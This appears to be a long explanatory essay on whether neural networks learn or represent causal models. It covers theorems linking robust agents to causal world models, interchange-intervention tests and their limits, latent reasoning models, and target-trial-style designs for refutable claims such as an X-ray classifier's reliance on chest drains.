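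Researchers can also produce such training material artificially. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) trained language models on simulated causal systems whose variables had meaningless names, and the models improved at causal questions about unfamiliar medical material. But those questions come with the rules of the system, so the training teaches a model to work out the consequences of known causes rather than to find unknown ones.

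## Looking for a causal model inside a network

Good answers and successful experiments are evidence about how a system behaves, but they don't establish claim D, that its internals hold a causal model that produces its answers. Discussions of that claim often conflate the statement that some part of a network causally affects its output with the statement that the network represents what causes what in the world.

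Every working part of a network is a cause of its output, even when the network has learned a correlation. Suppose a pneumonia classifier contains a unit that is active for films from portable scanners. If researchers switch the unit on by hand and the output rises from 6% to 36%, the unit is certainly a cause of the output. But scanners have no effect on pneumonia in this invented hospital, so the network has learned a correlation.

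One main argument for the second statement relies on what an agent can do, and the other on what happens when researchers alter a network's internal states.

### What an agent's decisions reveal

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem is weaker than its title, because the "model" can be a rule that takes the same action in every state. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves the much more specific result that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes nearly the best decisions after a wide enough range of changes to that environment.

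In their setting, an agent makes one decision, and a number U, the *utility*, measures how well it turns out. The agent's *regret* is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own. The changes are *local interventions*, which apply a fixed function to a variable regardless of the other variables, such as setting it to a constant, adding 5 to it, or turning every yes into a no. They also include mixtures, in which one change happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent is told what the change is but can't retrain.

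Suppose an agent has to decide whether to give antibiotics to a random patient in the invented hospital without seeing her film or notes. Compared with doing nothing, treatment is worth 4 if she has pneumonia and −1 if she doesn't. If p is the probability of pneumonia, the expected advantage of treating is 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, so the agent should treat when p is above 20%.

A researcher wants to use the agent's decisions to find out what p would be if the hospital moved everyone into intensive care. The agent decides to treat, which shows only that p is above 20%. To get the exact figure, the researcher mixes this change with one whose result is known. With probability q everyone goes to intensive care, and with probability 1 − q nobody has pneumonia. The expected advantage of treating is then

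q(5p − 1) − (1 − q) = 5pq − 1

which is positive when q is greater than 1/(5p). The researcher raises q in small steps until the agent switches from not treating to treating. An optimal agent switches at q = 0.4, so p = 1/(5 × 0.4) = 50%.

Similar mixtures show that p is 5% if everyone is an outpatient and 14% if the hospital changes nothing. The ward affects pneumonia, since p is 50% in intensive care and 5% for outpatients. The share x of patients in intensive care must satisfy 0.5x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.14, so it is 20%. The researcher has used a series of yes-or-no decisions to recover the arrow from ward to disease and all the probabilities that go with it.

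In the reversed hospital, where pneumonia sends people to intensive care, moving everyone into intensive care would leave p at 14%, and an optimal agent would not treat. The decisions of a sufficiently good agent can therefore show which of these two worlds it is in, even though the hospital's records are consistent with both.

The general proof starts from the utility and works backwards along the arrows, one variable at a time. It recovers the graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. The type of scanner isn't one of them in this example, so nothing can be learned about it from the agent's decisions. If the agent could see the type of scanner, that would influence its decision and therefore the utility, so the theorem would cover the scanner too.

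An imperfect agent gives a less precise estimate of p. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.36 and q = 0.44, and the researcher can only place p between 45% and 56%. Richens and Everitt proved that for small regret, the error grows in proportion to the regret. The researcher may also miss weak causal influences.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the utility. A prescription, for example, can't change whether the patient already had pneumonia. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions do change their environment, such as a robot in a factory.
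- No single decision is best whatever the environment is like.
- The probabilities and utilities aren't finely tuned to hide a variable's influence. Such exceptions have zero volume, as in the causal hierarchy theorem.
- The agent has low regret under *every* mixture of local interventions, including interventions on relevant variables it can't observe.

The last assumption is by far the most demanding, and a test in a few new hospitals falls far short of satisfying it. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes has learned part of the causal model, but the theorem doesn't specify which part.

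The theorem also implies that if the training data fit several causal graphs equally well, no training method can guarantee an agent of this kind, because an agent's policy depends on its training data.

The agent in the theorem learns about the change from a description, while real agents have to notice changes with their own senses. The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that this is unnatural. One of the theorem's authors replied in the comments that coping with an unannounced change is strictly harder, so an agent that can do it must also have learned the causal model. The reply is correct, but fewer agents will be able to cope with unannounced changes.

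### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem in which the environment stays the same and the goals vary. A *world model* here is a table of transition probabilities, the chances that action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and is competent at every goal of up to n steps, meaning that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

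In the proof, the agent has to choose between two goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and the agent will press it ten times. The first goal is for the door to open at most r times, and the second is for it to open more than r times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. The door opens more than 6 times with probability 0.65 but more than 7 times with probability only 0.38, so a good agent switches from the second goal to the first when r goes from 6 to 7. Someone who knows nothing about the door can infer from this switch that the probability of it opening on each press is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses, the range would be about a tenth as wide.

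For a transition with true probability P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.07. For any δ below 1, the bound shrinks as n grows. So even an agent that often fails must have learned accurate probabilities if it does reasonably well at very long tasks.

Richens and colleagues proved, however, that the policy of a short-sighted agent, one that is optimal only at goals it can reach in a single step, puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities. To open a door in one step, the agent only has to know which of two buttons is more likely to work. It would choose the same button whether the chances were 90% and 20% or 51% and 50%.

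This theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a world model in an X-ray classifier, which makes one decision about each film and never plans. The 2024 theorem covers single decisions, but only for agents that can cope with an enormous range of changes.

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where they knew the true probabilities. They trained agents on records of random actions. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly as the theorem predicts for the worst case. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, so in simple environments the method seems to work under weaker assumptions than the proof requires.

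Later papers have relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, covers agents that act partly at random and observe only part of their environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average, and shows that an agent with a partial view must keep certain distinctions in its memory. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), the agent doesn't receive a description of its task, so any world model has to be in its memory.

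In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue against assuming that an agent is competent at everything. They consider agents whose action depends only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is less than optimal, then for any fixed δ below 1, it does worse than δ allows on some long goal. They instead certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. Their procedure needs the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent against a known environment but can't discover an unknown one.

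Transition probabilities describe what follows from each action, so this knowledge is causal, at the second of Pearl's levels, if choosing an action amounts to an intervention. Nayebi states that condition as a separate assumption, and Jørgensen and colleagues' circularity result shows why the assumption is needed.

Transition probabilities don't determine how variables affect each other at a single moment. If a state consists of two variables, X and Y, almost any table of these probabilities fits both X → Y and Y → X. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new goals requires strictly less causal knowledge than coping with changed environments. Counterfactuals are even harder to infer. Nayebi proved that even an exact table generally isn't enough to answer counterfactual questions, unless the environment has no randomness.

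### Recovering a model from a policy

In these theorems, "the agent has learned a model" means that someone can calculate the model from the agent's *policy*, which specifies what it would do in every situation. In the antibiotics example, the researcher chose the variables, knew the utilities and did the algebra. An enormous lookup table that paired each change with the best decision would have given the same answers without containing a causal model.

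The LessWrong summary makes a similar objection. It describes a world model as a part of a mind that is used in thinking, whereas the theorem is only about behaviour. The recovered graph also depends on the variables the researcher picks. Someone could question the same language model about sodium and blood pressure, or about diet and life expectancy, and recover a different causal graph each time. It is hard to see how either graph could be *the* model inside the network. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

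The theorems still rule out a lookup table, because no finite table could list the infinitely many mixtures of changes. A real network with low regret on all of them would have to calculate its decisions, though the theorems don't show how.

Observing enough of the policy is also hard, because the proofs require the agent's decisions under a huge range of changes or goals, and most agents have been observed in only a few settings. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a world model guides the agent and derives bounds on what the agent will do in an unfamiliar environment. These bounds are a theoretical limit on what anyone can predict from behaviour alone.

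### Swapping internal states

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by examining the network's internal states. In *causal abstraction*, they propose a simple causal model of how the network gets its answers, match each variable in the model to a part of the network, and test whether interventions on the two have the same effects. The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy one internal state from the second run into the first, and compare the resulting answer with the simple model's prediction.

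Suppose a network receives two pairs of shapes and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. A plausible hypothesis is that it first computes whether the first pair matches (P), then whether the second pair matches (Q), and finally compares P with Q. Some researchers think a certain group of units represents P.

They start with an input in which only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". Then they copy the state of these units from another run. In run A only the second pair matches, and in run B neither pair does. The result depends on what the units hold:

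| What the copied units hold | Answer after copying from run A | Answer after copying from run B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the first pair matches (P) | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the second pair matches (Q) | Yes | No |
| The final answer | No | Yes |
| Nothing the network uses | No | No |

If the network answers "yes" both times, the results match the hypothesis that the units hold P and contradict the three alternatives. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

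This is much better evidence than finding that P can be decoded from the units. But the simple model describes a procedure for comparing shapes, so even a perfect score would not show that the network represents causes in the world. To show that a network represents the invented hospital's causal graph, researchers would need to find parts that represent ward, scanner and disease. Changing the ward part from "outpatient" to "intensive care" should change the network's estimates for both the scanner and the disease. Changing the scanner part as an intervention should not change the disease estimate, though it would raise that estimate in a network that had learned only the correlations.

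The best-known experiment of this type used the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves to predict which moves are legal next, and found a representation of the board in its internal states. When they edited this representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the edited board, even for boards unlike any in the training data, which shows that the network uses the representation. Richens and Everitt consider this much like having a causal model. But Richens and colleagues reserve the term "world model" for something that predicts how the state will change, which a representation of the current board can't do alone.

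Richens and colleagues also warn that such evidence risks circular reasoning, because a network that responds consistently to interventions on its internal states must already have something like a causal model. The warning would be fair if researchers had assumed this consistency, but in the Othello experiment they measured it, and the network could have responded inconsistently.

### When the mapping does the work

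A variable such as P rarely has its own group of units. Suppose a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0, and one unit holds P + Q while another holds P − Q. Copying just one of these units would not replace P while leaving Q unchanged. But half their sum is P and half their difference is Q, so researchers can convert the two units into P and Q, replace P, and convert the result back. The conversion is called an *alignment map*, and researchers usually train it to make the swaps succeed as often as possible.

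The map above is linear, meaning that it only adds, subtracts and rescales, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak conditions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm.

In the network that compares shapes, for example, if every input produces a different internal state, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the state and compute P and Q itself. After the swap, the map only has to produce an internal state that the rest of the network turns into the predicted answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network could be doing something else.

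Sutter and colleagues also showed the problem in experiments. Using non-linear maps on a task that compares pairs, they got an interchange-intervention accuracy of over 80% from networks with random, untrained weights. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Untrained models reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, and the smallest trained models could also be matched to the algorithm, although they can't do the task.

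Researchers can avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps. But a network might store a variable non-linearly, and a linear map could then miss a real causal model. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complicated the map may be. With enough freedom in that choice, a researcher can defend any causal model, as with the choice of which actions count as interventions.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no large pretrained language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do. This makes linear maps a reasonable first choice for language models. But if researchers have mostly looked with linear tools, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that non-linear variables are rare. Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about matching models to brain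 activity, and some consider even linear maps too permissive.

Researchers can also train the map on some inputs and test it on others. This detects a map that has only memorised its training examples, but not the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof, which works for every input. A more direct check is to repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network of the same design. If the untrained network scores just as well, the score comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned. Sutter and colleagues also found that as the Pythia models were trained, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the map may be more informative than the accuracy of the match.

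Even with a restricted map, many algorithms can fit the same network, as Méloux and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). Some of this variety is harmless. An algorithm that checks whether each pair differs makes the same predictions as one that checks whether it matches, with the labels reversed. But two algorithms with different steps may agree on every swap researchers have tried. A high score then supports both, and only a swap for which they predict different answers can distinguish them.

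### Visible patterns and working causes

As a shortcut, researchers often look for a pattern in a network's states that resembles reasoning. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested how reliable this is on *latent reasoning models*. These models pass a series of internal states, called latent thoughts, back into themselves before they answer, instead of writing out their reasoning in words.

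Earlier studies had found suggestive patterns in two such models. Coconut solved puzzles about finding a path through a graph, and its latent thoughts seemed to represent several possible paths at first and then only the right one. CODI solved arithmetic problems, and researchers could decode intermediate results from its latent thoughts, as if the model were using them as a scratchpad.

Aswal and colleagues trained both kinds of model on both tasks, starting from the small language model GPT-2. They also trained a control with Coconut's training schedule but without feeding internal states back into the model, which was supposed to produce the search. The control showed the same search pattern. On arithmetic, it yielded correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI did.

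They then removed the latent thoughts and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Graph puzzles | Graph puzzles, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, altered training schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

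Coconut solved the graph puzzles just as well without the thoughts that researchers had interpreted as a search. This alone doesn't prove that the thoughts did nothing when they were present, because a network may have a second way of reaching the answer that it uses when the first is missing.

Aswal and colleagues therefore also ran each model on a different problem and restored selected internal states from the original problem. On the graph puzzles, restoring the latent thoughts did not bring back the original answer, while restoring the states for the question was very effective. On arithmetic, restoring all the latent thoughts together had a strong effect in Coconut and CODI.

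It also had a strong effect in the Coconut model with the altered schedule, although that model did better at arithmetic when its latent thoughts were removed. The thoughts were influencing its answers but, on balance, making them worse.

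## How to write a causal claim that a test can refute

Aswal and colleagues could test the idea that latent thoughts carry out a search, because it predicts that removing the thoughts will lower accuracy. The claim "This pneumothorax model does not reason causally" makes no such prediction. A critic can cite the model's failure as proof if it misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, but can also say it succeeded by association if it finds them.

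The critic probably has something more specific in mind, for example that the model responds to the drain. Here is a version that could turn out to be false:

> On frontal films from this hospital that show a chest drain, painting out the drain lowers the probability of pneumothorax given by version 2.1 of the model. The average drop is at least 0.05 greater than the drop from an equally large edit elsewhere in the film.

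This claim names the model, the population of films, the feature, the action that changes it, the target (the model's output) and the contrast. It includes a second edit to test the rival explanation that any edit of that size would disturb the model. The claim fails if the whole 95% confidence interval for the extra fall lies below 0.05. If the interval includes 0.05, the test is inconclusive. Researchers have to choose the 0.05 threshold before they see the results, by judging which effects are too small to matter.

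### Writing down the ideal experiment first

Epidemiologists have a habit that helps with writing such claims. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, address researchers who want to know what a treatment does but have only medical records. They advise them to write the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could, the *target trial*, and then to analyse the records in a way that imitates it. The protocol has seven parts, which also suit a study of edited films:

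| Part of the protocol | Hernán and Robins's example: hormone therapy and breast cancer | The drain study |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Women within five years of menopause, with no history of cancer and no recent hormone therapy | Frontal films from one hospital, one per patient, on which a radiologist can see a drain |
| Strategies compared | Start oestrogen plus progestin and stay on it, or take no hormones | Paint out the drain, or make an equally large edit elsewhere |
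| Assignment | Random, and the women know which strategy they got | Every film gets both edits |
| Follow-up | Until diagnosis, death, loss of contact or five years | None, because the model answers at once |
| Outcome | Breast cancer diagnosed by an oncologist | The model's probability of pneumothorax |
| Contrast | The effect of being assigned to a strategy, and the effect of following it | The average difference between the two edited versions of a film |
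| Analysis | Compare five-year risks, with adjustments for dropping out and not following the strategy | Average the differences and compare the 95% interval with 0.05 |

Writing the protocol can expose a bad comparison. Some studies of hormone therapy and heart disease compared women who were already taking hormones with women who never had. The therapy raised the risk soon after women started it, so the long-term users may have included relatively few of the most susceptible women. Hernán and Robins point out that no randomised trial could compare those two groups. Comparing films with and without a drain is a similar mistake if the aim is to find the drain's effect on a classifier, because the patients with drains have already been treated.

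The drain study has a big advantage over the hormone trial because a model can process both versions of the same film, while a woman can't both take hormones and refuse them. If the model always gives the same output for the same version, Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference doesn't arise.

Moreno-Betancur, Wijesuriya and Carlin (2026), in *The Ideal Trial*, warn that researchers often design the target trial to fit their data and then lose sight of the original question. An *ideal* trial has a representative sample, perfect adherence, no missing data and no measurement error. The ideal trial defines the *estimand*, the exact quantity a study is meant to measure. In their example on breastfeeding and asthma, the ideal trial follows a representative sample of Melbourne-born babies from birth. The real study recruited children aged 11 to 15 months at immunisation sessions, and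 only if a parent or guardian could read English. Each of these differences could bias the result.

X-ray studies have the same problem. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a program to detect drains in films from the CheXpert collection and kept only the films with very high or very low scores. This gives cleaner labels, but films with obvious drains aren't representative of all films with drains, and a classifier may respond more strongly to them.

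The study also offers a way to compare films without editing them. Each test set has 100 films, divided equally among the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax (each present or absent), so the drain no longer predicts the disease. The patients in the four groups may still differ in other ways, such as how far the lung has collapsed.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers collect 200 films that meet the conditions (all the figures are invented). The model's average predicted probability of pneumothorax is 0.62 on the original films, 0.41 with the drain painted out, and 0.60 with an edit of the same size elsewhere.

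The last of these is a *placebo edit*. Like the inactive pill in a drug trial, it goes through the same process as the real treatment but leaves out the part under study. Painting out the drain lowers the average by 0.21, but a placebo edit lowers it by 0.02, so the drain-specific effect is 0.60 − 0.41 = 0.19. If the differences between the two edited versions have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% interval is

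0.19 ± 1.96 × 0.25/√200 = 0.19 ± 0.035

or about 0.155 to 0.225. All of it is above 0.05, so the claim survives.

The test could have refuted the claim. If the average difference had been zero, with the same spread, the interval would have run from −0.035 to 0.035, entirely below 0.05. With only 50 films, it would have run from −0.069 to 0.069, so the study would have been too small for an average difference of zero to refute the claim, however precisely the claim was stated.

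The interval accounts for chance in which films the researchers collected, but not for faults in the editing. If the placebo edit is in a blank corner of the film and the drain runs through the lung, part of the 0.19 may come from altering the image of the lung. A better placebo is a strip of the same lung, as long and wide as the drain and repainted by the same program.

Someone also has to check that the edits did what they were supposed to do. In *RadEdit* (2023), researchers tried to remove only the pneumothorax from a chest X-ray, but the chest drain disappeared too. They kept the drain by marking the areas of the pneumothorax and the drain for the program. Another method kept most of the drain but made it look more like a wire, left the pneumothorax in place, and added a face and arms.

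A radiologist should therefore inspect the edited films and reject the bad ones before anyone runs the model on them. Otherwise, a researcher could reject any film that gave an unwelcome result by arguing that the edit must have failed, which would make the test circular in the way Jørgensen and colleagues described.

Two of Hernán and Robins's checks for hidden bias are also useful here. One is to look at an outcome that the treatment shouldn't affect, such as pneumonia in the hormone study. If the X-ray model also has an output for broken collarbones, painting out the drain shouldn't change it. The other check is to reverse the treatment. If starting hormones and stopping them both seem to lower a woman's risk, at least one of the analyses is probably wrong. Researchers can reverse the X-ray edit by pasting drains into films that have none. If adding a drain and removing one both lower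 the output, the model is probably responding to traces of the editing.

### What the 0.19 leaves open

The study establishes that the model's output depends on the drain, as edited, in films of this kind, but the drain may not matter in every film. The average and standard deviation would be the same if the output differed by 0.52 in 73 of the films and not at all in the other 127.

The model may also use the lung. The 0.41 that remains without the drain could come from signs of the collapse or from another shortcut, such as a scanner label. To find out, researchers would have to remove the pneumothorax and keep the drain, as in *RadEdit*, and run a separate placebo edit for comparison. If the output also falls substantially in this test, the claim "it looks only at drains" is false, but "it uses drains" is still true.

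The study also doesn't show whether relying on drains does harm, because it doesn't measure how often the model misses untreated patients. A patient whose drain has been painted out of the film may have a lung collapse of quite a different size from that of a patient who never had a drain. To find out, the hospital would need films from untreated patients and the probability that sets off an alarm.

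The result has no bearing on whether the model can answer questions about interventions, discover causes or represent them internally.

### Removing the real drain

Painting out a drain may seem artificial, but comparing films taken before and after doctors remove it would not isolate the drain's effect. Doctors usually remove a drain because the lung has re-expanded, so the disease has changed too. If the average output fell from 0.62 to 0.20, the fall of 0.42 would be more than twice the drain-specific effect, but a model that completely ignored drains could produce the same fall.

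Taking the second film within minutes would give the lung less time to heal, but removing a drain can let air back into the chest. The patient's position or the scanner may also have changed.

The comparison is still useful to a hospital that wants to monitor recovery with the model, because it measures how the output changes in ordinary care. The pixel edit isolates the model's response to the drain. As with body mass index, there is more than one way to get to "no drain", so the writer has to specify which one the claim refers to.

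A study of real drain removals would also depend on hospital records. Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues (2025) say in *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* that the framework solves problems caused by incorrect design but not those caused by limitations of the data. Vart (2026) argues in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* that the word "emulation" may be too strong, since records can't reproduce random assignment or blinding.

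### A shorter version for language models

Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, examined 39 datasets and tasks. They concluded that a model could probably solve many of them by retrieving what it already knew. Some weren't about causes at all. One task gave the sentence "Ed remained to be convinced" and asked whether Ed was convinced. They propose four criteria, which they consider desirable but not all necessary:

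- **Causal rather than correlative.** The questions concern interventions or counterfactuals.
- **Open-ended.** The model doesn't choose from a fixed list of answers.
- **Scalable.** The test can add more variables. A model that has learned a general method should cope with one more, within limits.
- **Non-retrievable.** The content is fictional or uninformative, so the model can't look up the answer in what it has learned.

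The second criterion is the most debatable, because open answers are harder to mark and a closed question with good controls may be more informative. The fourth seems essential, but new questions are not enough to satisfy it. Yang and colleagues thought CLadder was perhaps the most advanced causal benchmark in 2024, but suspected that models could still answer its questions from prior knowledge. New questions can also share patterns that give away the answers, as the random forest result showed.

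Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping a generator and its questions private. If that isn't practical, they recommend always comparing the language model with a simpler model trained on the same public data. A refutable claim about a language model might then read:

> With reasoning switched on, this version of the model correctly answers at least 90% of questions about interventions in six-variable systems whose variables have meaningless names and whose causal graphs no published test has used. It scores at least 20 percentage points higher than a random forest trained on 10,000 questions from the same generator. When researchers delete a number that the answer depends on, the model's output states at least 90% of the time that the answer can't be determined.

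Each part of the test addresses a different rival explanation:

| Part of the test | Rival explanation | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| New causal graphs | The model has learned what to do with a few familiar graphs | It does badly on the new ones |
| Uninformative names | It recalls facts about the subject | It does badly without familiar names |
| Deleted information | It guesses from the wording | It goes on giving definite answers |
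| Simple baseline | The generator leaves patterns in the questions | The random forest scores about as well |

If the forest does as well as the language model, the test can't rule out that they used the same patterns, though it doesn't prove that they did. The questions also have to make clear what counts as a cause. As Yang and colleagues point out, if A causes B and B causes C, the answer to "Does A cause C?" depends on whether indirect causes count.

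### Whether the test measures causal reasoning

A model that passes the test can answer questions of this type. Whether its score measures "causal reasoning" depends on the test's *construct validity*, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it's intended to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for things like personality that they can't observe directly. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) complains that AI researchers often report benchmark results as if they were abilities.

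*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three ways of linking a score to an ability. The most demanding view requires that the ability exist inside the test-taker and cause the score, which is difficult to establish for language models. Another view requires only that the evidence justify the conclusions people draw from the score, but it gives little help in deciding what the ability is.

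Freiesleben prefers Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 proposal to define an ability by its relations to other abilities and to particular tasks. Researchers write down these relations, called a *nomological network*, before they build a test, and then check whether the scores are related as expected.

In the ACED experiments, models' scores on answering questions about interventions and on repairing faulty systems didn't predict each other well, though one might expect models that are good at the first to be good at the second. Either the tests are poor or "causal reasoning" isn't a single ability. Freiesleben says there is no straightforward way to resolve such conflicts but would often suspect the benchmark first. Here it seems at least as likely that causal reasoning isn't a single ability, given how many different claims the phrase covers.

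If researchers can redefine the ability whenever the scores disagree, no result can count against the claim that a model has it. They should say in advance which expected relations they would give up, and what they would conclude if the others failed. Agreement between tests can also mislead, since two tests may agree only because larger models do better on both. Kearns found that the abilities that standard methods extract from benchmark scores are often stand-ins for model size.

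The claim about the drain needs much less of this theory, because its target is simply a number that the model produces.

### What becomes of informal talk

Demanding this much precision could rule out many sensible causal claims. *The target trial framework in global health research* says that a causal question is not well defined if nobody can translate it into a hypothetical randomised trial. Vandenbroucke and colleagues object that, under a similar rule, high blood pressure and carrying a BRCA1 gene variant could no longer count as causes of disease, and epidemiologists would study only interventions. Pearl counts sex as a cause, whether or not anyone can manipulate it, because other variables, such as height, respond to it.

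The objection is right that a radiologist who says "it's just looking at the drains" is saying something meaningful, and perhaps true, before anyone has designed an image edit to test the claim. Complete precision is also impossible, since even "paint out the drain" doesn't specify what texture should replace it.

The radiologist's comment is meaningful, but it isn't yet a finding. It is a good reason to count how many of the missed cases show drains, and then to edit some films. Until somebody has done that, the comment doesn't belong in a paper's results section or among a hospital's reasons for rejecting a product.

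How much detail a claim needs depends on who disputes it. If the critic and the model's developer both accept the placebo edit and the 0.05 limit before anyone runs the model, they can settle their disagreement about the drain without agreeing on what reasoning is.
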